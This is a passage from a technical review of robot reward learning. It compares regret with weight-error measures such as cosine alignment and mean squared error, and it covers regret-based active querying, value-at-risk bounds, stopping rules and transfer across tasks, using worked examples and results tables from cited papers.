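The usual alternative, which the paper calls the entropy approach, is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights most. The paper compares the two approaches on three simulated tasks, with 200 repetitions and ten questions in each. In the first task, called Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and the score has four features. The entropy approach ended with more accurate weights, but the two did about equally well on behaviour. The regret approach had the lower path error between the second and eighth questions, and the entropy approach was slightly ahead in the last two.

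The regret approach did better than the entropy approach on the larger problems. In Extended Driver, which adds features such as acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car, the regret approach had a mean and median path error close to zero after eight questions. The entropy approach still had a median error of about 0.05 after ten, and a quarter of its runs were much worse. In Mobile, a robot crosses a site with 18 areas that the user wants it to use or avoid. The regret approach found the ideal path in nearly all runs after five questions. The entropy approach had a median error of zero after eight, but its mean error was still about 0.15. Neither approach learned the weights well in Mobile.

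The regret-based questions were also easier to answer. In Driver, simulated users gave the answer that fits their weights with an average probability of 0.94 for regret-based questions and 0.84 for entropy-based ones. The probabilities were 0.96 and 0.92 in Extended Driver, and 0.99 for both in Mobile. If each path would be a bad choice for someone who wanted the other, their scores are likely to differ clearly, and under the noisy-choice formula, a larger difference makes errors less likely.

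That advantage depends on people behaving like the formula, and the paper includes no user study. The comparison also somewhat favours the regret approach, because path error is close to the quantity it is designed to reduce. But the method worked even though the fixed 0.85 didn't match the simulated users, whose error rate varied with the similarity of the paths.

### Calculating regret from a sample of weights

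The algorithm only computes regret between the weight vectors it drew in the first step. If none of them leads to the path a person wants, the robot will never show that path, and its estimate of the worst-case regret may be too low. Drawing more vectors at random is an inefficient fix, because many of them would lead to nearly the same path.

In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues choose the sample to limit the regret for every possible weight vector, including those they never tried. They start by planning for people who care about only one feature. In the three-trajectory task, the planner returns C for weights (0, 1) and A for (1, 0), each with a score of 1.

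The robot hasn't yet planned for the weights halfway between, (0.5, 0.5), where A and C both score 0.6. The best possible score there is at most 1, because the best possible score is a convex function of the weights and so never rises above a straight line between two known values. The regret of using A or C at (0.5, 0.5) is therefore at most 0.4. This is the largest such bound, so the robot plans there next and finds B, which scores 0.7. The actual regret was 0.1, but the robot couldn't have known that without planning.

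With B in the sample, the largest remaining gap is 0.075, at weights (0.375, 0.625) and (0.625, 0.375). The robot plans for both and finds nothing better, so the limit drops to zero. After five planning problems, it has shown that A, B and C are enough for any person whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Botros and colleagues work with costs, so their curves bend the other way. With more features, they use a linear programme to find the largest gap. They tested the method on paths for a vehicle with a limited turning circle. With two features and seven sampled weight vectors, the maximum regret averaged 0.03, compared with 0.14 for evenly spread samples. With four features and 24 samples, the average was 0.05, compared with 0.34. They got these figures by checking each sample against 1,000 random weight vectors.

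If the robot already has a belief, it can multiply the limit for each region by the probability that the person's weights lie there, and leave improbable regions coarse. The guarantee is weaker if the planner isn't exact. For example, if the planner's paths have costs at most 10% above the minimum and the relative gaps in the sample are at most 5%, some sampled path will have a cost no more than 1.1 × 1.05, or about 1.16, times the minimum.

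Better trajectory samples also helped a simulated robot learn preferences. Over ten questions, it learned with less error from these samples than from uniform ones, whether it picked its questions at random or by maximum regret. Adding more uniform samples didn't eliminate the difference. The simulated users never made mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with noisy answers.

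### High-confidence bounds on the loss

The worst-case regret over all weights is often too pessimistic to be useful, and the average can hide a serious risk. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) proposes a figure between the two. Its example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before anyone uses the robot, Brown and Niekum want an upper limit on how much worse it is than the best possible robot by the demonstrator's standards. If the limit is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

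Policy loss evaluates a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, instead of a single trajectory. It is the policy's regret averaged over the robot's possible starting situations.

They use a limit called value at risk, a term from finance. The value at risk at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with a probability of at least α. In the three-trajectory task, trajectory A has a 0.3 probability of losing nothing, a 0.6 probability of losing 0.1, and a 0.1 probability of losing 0.32. Its value at risk is 0.1 at a level of 0.9 but 0.32 at a level of 0.95. The value at risk at 0.9 would still be 0.1 if the worst loss were 32 instead of 0.32, so the choice of level matters when a rare failure could be catastrophic.

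Brown and Niekum estimate this limit by sampling. The robot draws N weight vectors from its belief, finds the best policy for each and calculates how much its own policy would lose. It then sorts the losses from smallest to largest and reports the one at position

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where z depends on how much confidence the user wants that the sample hasn't understated the value at risk. For 95% confidence, z is about 1.645. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the robot reports the 961st loss instead of the 950th. With only 100 samples it has to report the 99th, so a small sample gives a more cautious limit.

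Brown and Niekum compare their value-at-risk bound with one that assumes nothing about which weights are likely. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the loss can't exceed the largest difference in any one feature between the demonstrations and the robot's behaviour. Suppose the person demonstrates B and the robot does A. The features differ by 0.3 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.5, although the true loss is 0.1. A loss of 0.5 would require the weights (0, 1), and someone with those weights would have demonstrated C. Value at risk gives little importance to weights that contradict the demonstrations in this way. In a grid navigation task and a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum found their bound tighter and more accurate than the one based on feature differences. Their bound also works with partial or imperfect demonstrations.

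The 95% confidence covers only the error from using a limited sample, not the error from a wrong belief about the weights. That belief depends on a number that the user has to choose for how close to optimal the demonstrator is. A robot that is confident in the wrong weights would report a low limit on its regret with high confidence.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose questions, to try to lower the value at risk of the robot's policy. Bajgar and colleagues object that high regret from one starting point may come from a mistake the robot makes much later. In the coffee task, a robot might have high regret at the cabinet because it will make a mistake above the laptop, so asking the person what to do at the cabinet would help little.

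Their own method looks at immediate regret, which is the loss from a single choice if every later choice is ideal. The goal is a policy whose total regret is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ under the robot's belief. To reach it, they count a choice as wrong if it loses ε(1 − γ) or more, where γ is a discount factor that makes each step count slightly less than the one before. This threshold works because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to

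ε(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε

For example, if ε is 1 and γ is 0.9, each choice may lose up to 0.1. The robot asks for a demonstration from the starting point that should reveal the most about which of its choices are wrong. Once it knows that one action is worse than another, it doesn't need to find out by how much.

Bajgar and colleagues prove limits on the expected number of demonstrations this takes, for problems with finitely many situations and actions. They also show that an earlier method based on entropy can get stuck. That method looks for situations in which the demonstrator's next action is hard to predict. If two actions are equally good, the next action stays unpredictable however much the robot learns, so the robot can keep asking about the same situation forever.

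### Deciding when to stop

A robot can use the same calculations to decide when it has learned enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests two stopping criteria. Under the first, the robot stops when it is confident that its regret is low. Under the second, it stops when it is confident that its policy improves on a baseline by a given percentage, which could suit a user who wants something better than the present system but doesn't need the ideal. In a user study, robots reached the performance that people asked for without needing too many demonstrations or perfectly optimal ones.

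Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, apply the regret criterion to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as well. They divide regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than random. The robot stops when

P(normalised regret ≤ ε) ≥ α

with the probability taken from its belief. In the three-trajectory task, B has a normalised regret of 0 under (0.5, 0.5) and 0.47 under either of the other candidates. If ε is 0.1 and α is 0.95, the original belief gives a probability of only 0.6, so the robot continues. After the person has picked B over A, it is 0.80. If they then pick B over C, it rises to 0.89, and if they pick B over A again, it reaches 0.957 and the robot stops.

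The last of those answers was to a question the person had already answered. The update treats it as new evidence, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time would probably misunderstand it again. A robot that counts repeated or similar answers as independent can therefore stop too early.

Larian and colleagues compared the regret rule with two others in a simulated five-by-five grid. One of the others stops when uncertainty about the weights is low enough, and the other stops when the robot's policy no longer changes. The table gives each rule's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule stops too soon or fails to stop in time.

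| Feedback | Regret rule | Entropy rule | Policy stops changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Emergency stops | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The regret rule beats the entropy rule throughout because a robot can have a good policy while it is still quite unsure of the weights. Larian and colleagues conclude that the regret rule is more reliable across feedback types, but only the result for demonstrations is good enough to rely on. The robot's limit on its regret fell close to zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons it levelled off above zero, and with emergency stops it kept fluctuating, even after about 40.

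The scores are also averages over a range of thresholds, which for the regret rule ran from ε = 0.1 to 1.5. Any threshold above 1 accepts a policy that is worse than random, so the averages don't show how well the rule would work at a threshold someone would choose in practice.

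## How does regret differ from error in the learned weights?

Weight error is any measure of the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. It is quick to calculate because it requires only the two weight vectors, whereas computing regret requires a planner. Weight error also has the same value in every task, but it contains no information about what the arm will do.

Both measures need the true weights, so experimenters mostly use them with simulated users. Without the true weights, researchers can still check how well the robot's belief predicts a person's answers to further questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* reports this as a log-likelihood and describes it as more suitable for comparing methods because it can't be interpreted directly in terms of reward.

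### Two measures of weight error

In their review of measures used in human-robot interaction, Wilde and Alonso-Mora list two kinds of weight error. Cosine alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

alignment = (θ̂ · θ*) / (‖θ̂‖ ‖θ*‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the individual weights:

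mean squared error = (1/n) × [(θ̂₁ − θ*₁)² + … + (θ̂ₙ − θ*ₙ)²]

where n is the number of features. In the three-trajectory task, the true weights were (0.5, 0.5) and the robot estimated (0.7, 0.3). The alignment is 0.93 and the mean squared error is 0.04. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* converts alignment into an error between 0 and 1 by taking half of one minus the cosine. An alignment of 0.93 then becomes an error of about 0.04, and an alignment of 0.98 becomes 0.01.

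Mean squared error depends on the length of the vectors. If the robot estimated (1, 1), the estimate would have the right direction and the robot would plan the ideal trajectory in every task, but the mean squared error would be 0.25, about six times that of (0.7, 0.3). If all weight vectors have a length of one, mean squared error equals 2(1 − alignment)/n, so mean squared error and alignment always rank estimates in the same order of closeness.

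Both measures also depend on the units of the features. Suppose the designer records the first feature in units a tenth of the size. Its values become ten times as large, so its weights must be divided by ten to compensate. The true weights are now (0.05, 0.5) and the estimate is (0.07, 0.3). Every trajectory keeps the same score under both, so the robot plans the same motion and its regret is still 0.1, but the alignment rises from 0.93 to 0.99. Alignment figures from tasks with different features are therefore hard to compare.

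### Why different weights can give the same motion

If the two weights in the three-trajectory task add up to 1, the planner returns B when the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. It returns A above that range and C below it. With true weights of (0.5, 0.5), regret is 0 inside the range and 0.1 outside it.

| Estimated weights | Alignment | Mean squared error | Trajectory | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
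| (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.981 | 0.010 | B | 0 |
| (0.62, 0.38) | 0.972 | 0.014 | B | 0 |
| (0.63, 0.37) | 0.968 | 0.017 | A | 0.1 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.928 | 0.040 | A | 0.1 |
| (1.00, 0) | 0.707 | 0.250 | A | 0.1 |

Raising the first weight from 0.62 to 0.63 increases regret by 0.1, although the alignment hardly changes. Raising it further, to 1, adds no regret, even though the robot then gives no weight to a feature that the person values as much as the other.

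Wilde, Kulić and Smith built a learning method on this pattern in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019). An equivalence region is the set of weight vectors for which the planner returns the same trajectory. The three-trajectory task has three regions, one each for A, B and C. With more features, a region is a wedge with flat sides. This is because its trajectory has to score at least as well as every alternative, and each alternative adds one linear condition on the weights.

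Their robot holds a belief over regions instead of individual weight vectors, and it asks questions that should rule out as many regions as possible. The method did better in simulations than a related technique. But in some tasks, any question affects only a few regions, so the robot learns slowly. This is partly why the same researchers began using regret to choose questions.

A task can have many weights but few distinct paths. The Mobile task from the previous section has 19 weights to learn, but when the researchers sampled weights and planned a path for each, they got only 5 to 32 distinct paths for each pair of start and goal. In principle, five yes-or-no answers can single out one of 32 paths, so it is unsurprising that the regret-based method succeeded after five questions. That is too few answers to determine 19 numbers with any precision, which would explain why the weight error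 stayed high.

Mobile's planner moves on a grid, so a limited number of paths is expected. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* shows something similar in Driver, where the car's motion is continuous. Wilde, Kulić and Smith drew 3,000 random weight vectors, planned a path for each, and plotted the distributions of weight error and path error. The weight error was spread evenly over its range, while the path error was concentrated at a few values.

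Some of this concentration may come from the planner. In the paper's learning experiments, the optimiser for Driver sometimes returned poor paths, so the researchers kept a set of precomputed paths and used one whenever it scored better. If they also did this for the 3,000 samples, many weight vectors would have received the same path.

### What happens when the plan switches

At the edge of an equivalence region, two trajectories have the same score under the estimated weights, so a tiny change in the estimate can change which one scores higher. Their scores usually differ under the person's own weights. In the example, A and B both score 0.70 when the estimate is (0.625, 0.375), but B scores 0.1 higher under the person's weights.

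The regret from a switch depends on how far the edge is from the true weights. If the person's true weights were (0.6, 0.4), much closer to the edge, A would score 0.68 and B 0.70, so planning A by mistake would produce a regret of only 0.02. If the true weights were exactly on the edge, the person would be indifferent between the two, and a switch would produce no regret.

Regret also never falls as an estimate moves away from the true weights in a straight line, though it can stay level. As the error grows, the planner gives up more of what the person wants in exchange for whatever the error exaggerates. Weight error and regret can therefore rank two estimates in opposite orders only if the estimates err in different directions.

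In the vehicle example from the section on calculating regret, two estimates of the weights have the same error but very different regret. The vehicle can choose how tightly to turn on its way to the goal, and its path has two features, length and squared jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and here it stands for discomfort or risk. The user gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The estimates are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), so both have an alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01. The first exaggerates the importance of jerk and leads to a regret of 0.08. The second exaggerates the importance of length and leads to a regret of 0.52, presumably because the vehicle can make the path a little shorter only by turning much more sharply. Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that alignment doesn't reflect how sensitive the best path is to the weights. When they move the goal,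 the second estimate becomes the better one.

### How well does alignment predict regret?

Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations with three planning problems to find out how often this happens outside constructed examples. The first was a version of the vehicle task with a third feature, closeness to people. The second was Driver, with four features. In the third, a robot arm served drinks, and eight features described the choice of drink and how the arm moved over a plate and a stove. The trajectories for this problem came from a real robot.

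They drew 100 weight vectors, with each weight a random number between 0 and 1, instead of running a learning algorithm. They picked some of the vectors as simulated users and treated all 100 as estimates that a robot might have learned. For each user in each task instance, they measured the correlation between the estimates' alignment and their relative reward, which is the robot's score divided by the ideal score (equivalently, one minus relative regret). Forty repetitions produced 1,000 combinations of user and instance.

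| Planning problem | Mean Pearson correlation | Lowest and highest Pearson correlation | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.41 | −0.30 and 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Driver | 0.45 | −0.39 and 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | −0.06 and 0.87 | 0.42 |

A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A correlation of 0.45 means that a line accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in relative reward. The Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently reward rises with alignment even if the relationship is curved, isn't much stronger. In a few instances the correlation is negative, meaning that better-aligned estimates tended to produce worse motions.

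Wilde and Alonso-Mora sort the results into four patterns:

- In some instances, relative reward rises roughly in a straight line with alignment.
- In easy instances, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 already lead to nearly ideal motion, so alignment makes the robot look worse than it is.
- In others, relative reward is low until alignment is very close to 1. For one user of the vehicle, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than 0.25 on a normalised scale.
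- In the rest, there is little or no relationship.

An alignment of 0.8 may also be weak evidence of learning, since a robot that has learned nothing can reach it. If all the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, two unrelated weight vectors have an average alignment of about 0.8 with three features and 0.76 with eight, because vectors with no negative weights are never more than 90 degrees apart. If weights can be negative and every direction is equally likely, the average is 0.

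Real learning might produce stronger or weaker correlations than these. A robot that has asked good questions has estimates close to the true weights, so there is less variation for alignment to explain. The remaining errors are also not random, because answers to comparisons tend to correct errors that affect which motion a person prefers and leave the others uncorrected. Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that their planning problems are fairly simple and that it is still unclear how severe the problem is in real settings.

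A level of alignment that is safe in one task may not be safe in another. Wilde, Kulić and Smith tested five versions of Driver, with the other car starting in a different place in each, and found that estimates with a weight error of up to 0.01 always led to the ideal path. That range corresponds to an alignment of at least 0.98. Yet at an alignment of 0.98, the vehicle lost 8% of its relative reward with one of the two estimates.

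### How large can regret be at a given alignment?

Wilde and Alonso-Mora state a theorem that the difference between the ideal score and the robot's score has no upper limit whenever alignment is below 1, however close it is to 1. This seems to leave alignment with no value as a guarantee, but a short argument does give an upper limit in a task where the features are limited.

Regret is the true weights applied to the difference in features between the ideal trajectory and the learned one:

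regret = θ* · (Φ(ideal) − Φ(learned))

The planner chose the learned trajectory because no other scores higher under the estimate, so

θ̂ · (Φ(ideal) − Φ(learned)) ≤ 0

Subtracting a quantity that is zero or negative can't make the regret smaller, and therefore

regret ≤ (θ* − θ̂) · (Φ(ideal) − Φ(learned))

In the three-trajectory task, the weights differ by (−0.2, 0.2) and the features of B and A differ by (−0.3, 0.5). The limit is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, and the actual regret is 0.1. The remaining 0.06 is the regret when the true and estimated weights are swapped, so the limit is the sum of the two regrets that the robot in the previous section used to choose its questions.

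To express the limit in terms of alignment, recall that multiplying θ̂ by a positive number doesn't change the plan. The inequality therefore holds for every such multiple, including the one closest to θ*. If the angle between the vectors is below 90 degrees, the distance from θ* to that closest multiple is the length of θ* times the sine of the angle. Let D be the largest distance between the feature vectors of any two trajectories in the task. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

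regret ≤ D × ‖θ*‖ × sin(angle between θ̂ and θ*)

The regret of any estimate is at most D × ‖θ*‖. The next table shows the maximum possible regret, as a fraction of this bound, at different levels of alignment.

| Alignment | Angle | Limit on regret, as a share of D × ‖θ*‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 3° | 0.04 |

An alignment of 0.98 allows regret of up to a fifth of the ceiling, even though it is only 0.02 below a perfect 1. When the alignment is close to 1, halving this limit on regret means cutting the gap to about a quarter of its size.

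The limit is compatible with the theorem only if the theorem covers tasks with feature differences of any size. Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), the estimated weights are (0.6, 0.4), and the robot can choose between trajectory P with features (0, 10) and trajectory Q with features (7, 0). The person would score P at 5 and Q at 3.5. Under the estimate, P scores 4 and Q scores 4.2, so the robot chooses Q and the regret is 1.5. If every feature were a hundred times as large, the regret would be 150, but the alignment would still be 0.98. In any one task where the robot's reach, speed and working time are limited, D is usually limited too, and regret then has to approach zero as alignment approaches 1.

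Relative regret is 30% in both versions of this example. If all features and weights are positive, it has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the features at all. Divide each true weight by its estimate, which gives 0.83 and 1.25 here, and call the smaller ratio m and the larger one M. The argument has three steps:

1. The learned trajectory's score under the true weights is at least m times its score under the estimate.
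2. Its score under the estimate is at least as high as the ideal trajectory's.
3. The ideal trajectory's score under the estimate is at least 1/M times its score under the true weights.

The robot therefore gets at least m/M, or two thirds, of the ideal score, so relative regret can't exceed one third. The same limit applies to costs if the ratio is inverted. It also applies to both estimates in the vehicle example, where the larger loss was 8%.

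The limit disappears if the estimate gives no weight to something the person values. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.2) and the estimate is (1, 0), which also has an alignment of 0.98. Given trajectories with features (0.9, 100) and (1, 0), the robot picks the second. The person scores them at 20.9 and 1, so relative regret is 95%. Two estimates with the same alignment can therefore carry very different risks, and the one that leaves out a feature is more dangerous if that feature can take large values.

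### A similar limit outside robotics

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a related limit on regret for automated decision rules, such as a rule for choosing who receives a donated kidney. The rule scores each candidate with a weighted sum of features and picks the one with the highest score. The weights add up to 1, and each feature is between 0 and 1. If the weight error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, is at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε.

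The limit of 2ε follows because the error can change the score of any rule by at most ε. The learned rule may therefore look up to ε better than it is, while the ideal rule looks up to ε worse. Under the same conditions, the inequality for trajectories gives a limit of ε, because no feature can differ by more than 1 between two options.

Flanigan and Si also calculate the exact worst-case regret for a given estimate. They search for the pair of options with the greatest regret among pairs where the estimate doesn't favour the better option. This is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For true weights of (0.5, 0.5) and an estimate of (0.7, 0.3), their lemma gives a limit of 0.8, the tighter inequality gives 0.4, and the linear programme gives 0.29. The regret in the three-trajectory task is lower, at 0.1, because the task doesn't contain the worst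 possible pair.

A further simulation used 40 artificial people with random weights on five features. In each decision, the rule had to choose one of five candidates. The learner assumed people follow the noisy-choice formula, but when the simulated people were indifferent or torn between two candidates, they instead flipped a coin, went by the most important feature that clearly favoured one side, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The weight error was between 14% and 24% of its maximum, while the average regret over 300 random decisions was far lower.

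| What people do when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret here is measured as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates in a decision, and worst-case regret as a share of the largest possible difference. Choosing by the most important feature causes more regret than flipping a coin on average, but less in the worst case. When the resulting rule makes a mistake, it tends to rely too heavily on a feature the person considers important.

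Flanigan and Si found that cosine alignment tracked average regret closely, whereas Wilde and Alonso-Mora found only a weak relationship. Averaging probably accounts for much of the difference. As the error in the weights grows, regret in a single task stays level for long stretches and then jumps. The jumps come at different points in different tasks, so an average over 300 decisions is much smoother. The candidates' features also varied independently over their whole range, which is unlikely in a kitchen, where a longer path is often also safer. Alignment may therefore be a reasonable guide to average performance over many varied tasks even when it is a poor guide to performance in one of them.

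### When is weight error the better measure?

Weight error matters separately from regret if someone reads the weights as a description of what the person values. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, when people who were undecided went by their most important feature, the learned weights exaggerated that feature. Its share of the total weight was 0.13 too high on average, and it was too high in 38 of the 40 runs. When people favoured candidates like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs. An average regret of 1% or 3% does not reveal either distortion. A hospital that published such weights as a statement of the person's priorities would misrepresent those priorities, even if the rule nearly always picked the right patient.

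Computing regret requires planning, which can take too much computation. This is partly why *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* compares rankings of trajectories instead. Comparing rankings also works for neural networks, whose weights can't be compared one by one with a person's priorities.

The other main use of weight error is for a robot that will work in places nobody has tested. Suppose an arm learns to carry coffee in a kitchen without a laptop. Its weight for passing over a laptop may be completely wrong, but that feature is zero for every path in the kitchen, so the mistake adds nothing to regret. Weight error includes the mistake from the start. If the arm then moves to a desk with a laptop on it, low regret in the kitchen does not guarantee low regret there. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that in the worst case a robot with nearly ideal results in one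 task can lose almost all the available reward in another. The limit based on the angle between the weight vectors applies to every task with the same features, as long as D is large enough to cover that task.

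## Does low regret in one task predict low regret in another?

Regret applies to one task instance, a single planning problem with its own start, goal and surroundings. The robot can reuse its learned weights in any other instance with the same features, but an error in those weights that causes no regret in one instance can cause high regret in another.

### The same estimates with a different goal

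In the vehicle example from the previous section, two estimates had the same weight error, but one overrated jerk and the other overrated path length. Wilde and Alonso-Mora planned a path with each set of weights, then moved the goal and planned again.

| Weights used for planning | Score, original goal | Regret, original goal | Score, new goal | Regret, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the user's own | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
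| (0.4, 0.6), overrates jerk | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4), overrates length | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

With the new goal, the estimate that overrates length earns the ideal score, and the one that overrates jerk loses 0.17, or about 5% in relative terms. (The published table gives the first estimate a relative reward of 0.1, which must be a misprint, because a score equal to the ideal means a relative reward of 1.) Which estimate an experimenter would keep therefore depends on whether they tested only the original goal or only the new one.

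The reversal is possible because the weights at which the planner switches paths depend on which paths are available in that instance. Presumably the new goal has no sharp short cut like the one that misled the robot that overrates length. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also plotted the robot's score against its estimate for five users, and the curves for the two goals are very different.

### What a good training result guarantees

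Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove a worst-case result in their Theorem 2. If an estimate earns a relative reward of at least δ in the training instance, for some δ below 1, there are test instances in which the only lower limit on its relative reward is 0. Even a relative reward of 99% in training therefore doesn't guarantee one above 0 in testing.

A robot with no regret in one task can lose almost all of the ideal score in another, as an invented example shows. In the three-trajectory task, where the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), a robot with the estimate (0.6, 0.4) plans the ideal trajectory and has no regret. A second task allows negative features and has two trajectories, P with (20, −18) and Q with (−20, 40). The person scores P at 1 and Q at 10. Under the robot's estimate, P scores 4.8 and Q scores 4, so the robot chooses P and loses 90% of the ideal score. If P's second feature were −19.8,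 the robot would still choose P and would lose 99%.

The theorem establishes that such instances exist, but not how often a robot would meet one, and the example needs large features that nearly cancel out. If all features and weights are positive, the limit from the previous section, based on the ratios between true and estimated weights, applies to every task with those features. A training result can then guarantee something about other tasks. The planner returns B in the three-trajectory task only if the estimated first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, and for any estimate in that range the limit on relative regret is 40% or less. Zero regret in that task therefore rules out the worst failures elsewhere, because the task has competing trajectories on both sides of the ideal one. Zero regret in a task with only one sensible path would guarantee nothing about other tasks, because almost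 any estimate would produce it.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest that when many estimates do equally well in training, the robot could pick the one whose worst case in later tasks is least bad. Suppose the robot has learned only that B was ideal, so the true first weight could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625. By the same limit, an estimate at the edge of that range could lose up to 64% in a later task, while the one in the middle could lose at most 40%.

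### Two sets of correlations that disagree

Two papers with the same first author use simulations to study how often low regret fails to carry over between tasks, and their results are rather different. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, the source of the question-asking method described earlier, reports a separate experiment with 40 simulated users for the Driver task and 200 estimates of each user's weights. It measures the path error of every estimate in one training scenario and in five test scenarios, which differ only in the starting state of the other car. It repeats this for Extended Driver, and for Mobile with different pairs of start and goal.

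Wilde and Alonso-Mora used the random weight vectors described in the previous section. They chose one training instance and compared the relative reward of all 100 estimates there with their relative reward in other instances. The table gives Pearson correlations from both papers. The last column shows how well the weights alone predicted the result, using weight error in the earlier paper and cosine alignment in the later one.

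| Source | Task | Training result and test result | Weights and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* | Driver | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| | Extended Driver | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| | Mobile | None observed | None observed |
| Wilde and Alonso-Mora | Vehicle | 0.44 on average (−0.50 to 0.97) | 0.41 on average |
| | Driver | 0.48 on average (−0.57 to 0.90) | 0.45 on average |
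| | Serving drinks | 0.80 on average (−0.21 to 1.00) | 0.45 on average |

In the earlier paper, regret in training predicts performance in new scenarios far better than weight error does. In the later paper, it has hardly any advantage over weight error except in the drink-serving task. Both papers use the same Driver simulation, yet the correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.48. Neither paper tests why, so the explanation that follows is inferred from their set-ups.

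Pooling probably explains part of the difference. The earlier paper reports one correlation for each measure, apparently across all 40 users, whereas the later one averages correlations calculated separately for each user and instance. Suppose one user's two estimates have regrets of 0 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0 in testing, while another user's have 0.8 and 0.9 in training and 0.9 and 0.8 in testing. For each user, the estimate that did better in training did worse in testing, so the correlation is −1. Across all four estimates, however, the correlation is 0.97, because the second user's regrets are high in both training and testing. A pooled correlation can therefore largely reflect that some users are harder to satisfy than others. A developer choosing between two estimates for the same user needs the correlation within users.

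The users also differ. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* draws their weights from the unit circle, which includes negative values, and notes that some of the resulting users are irrational, such as one who would reward the car for not following the road. If the estimates varied as widely, some would have had the wrong sign on an important feature and failed in every scenario, making their failures easy to predict. In the later paper, all weights are between 0 and 1, so no estimate can get a sign wrong.

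The choice of instances may also have lowered the later figures, since a correlation is hard to detect when results hardly vary. In two of the Driver instances that Wilde and Alonso-Mora plot, almost every estimate was close to ideal for four of the five users.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the correlations for the vehicle and Driver weak. That is fair for the vehicle but understates the result for Driver, where the mean Spearman correlation was 0.76. The estimates that did best in training tended to do best in testing, although the relationship between training and test losses wasn't linear. This is enough to choose between estimates, but not to promise a user that the loss will stay below 5%. For serving drinks, the median correlation was 0.91, but a minority of cases with poor or even negative correlations pulled the mean down to 0.80.

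### When the training task can't reveal what the test task needs

The failure in Mobile is different because no measure of training performance could have prevented it. Mobile's features are local, meaning that each concerns a single area of the site, so a route between two points gives little information about what the user thinks of areas that no sensible route between them would cross. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* concludes that its regret measure suits tasks with global features, such as speed or distance from other traffic, which matter wherever the robot goes.

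Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that feedback in one environment may not be enough to learn a person's preferences in another. Feedback can only reveal how the person values the feature differences between trajectories in that environment. If a second environment allows feature differences that no combination of those in the first can reproduce, some wrong weight vector fits all possible feedback in the first environment but contradicts feedback in the second. Even unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the first environment can't rule out that weight vector.

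Transfer can also work in only one direction. Larian and colleagues show two small gridworlds with the same two features and the same true weights but different layouts. Every set of weights that fits the best behaviour in one also fits the best behaviour in the other, but the reverse isn't true. For example, suppose a second task is added to the three-trajectory task, and it offers only D, with features (1, 0), and E, with features (0, 0.2). The person prefers D, and the robot will choose D as long as its estimate of the first weight is above about 0.17. Any estimate with zero regret in the three-trajectory task therefore has zero regret in the second task too. But an estimate of (0.9, 0.1) has zero regret in the second task and a regret of 0.1 in the three-trajectory task.

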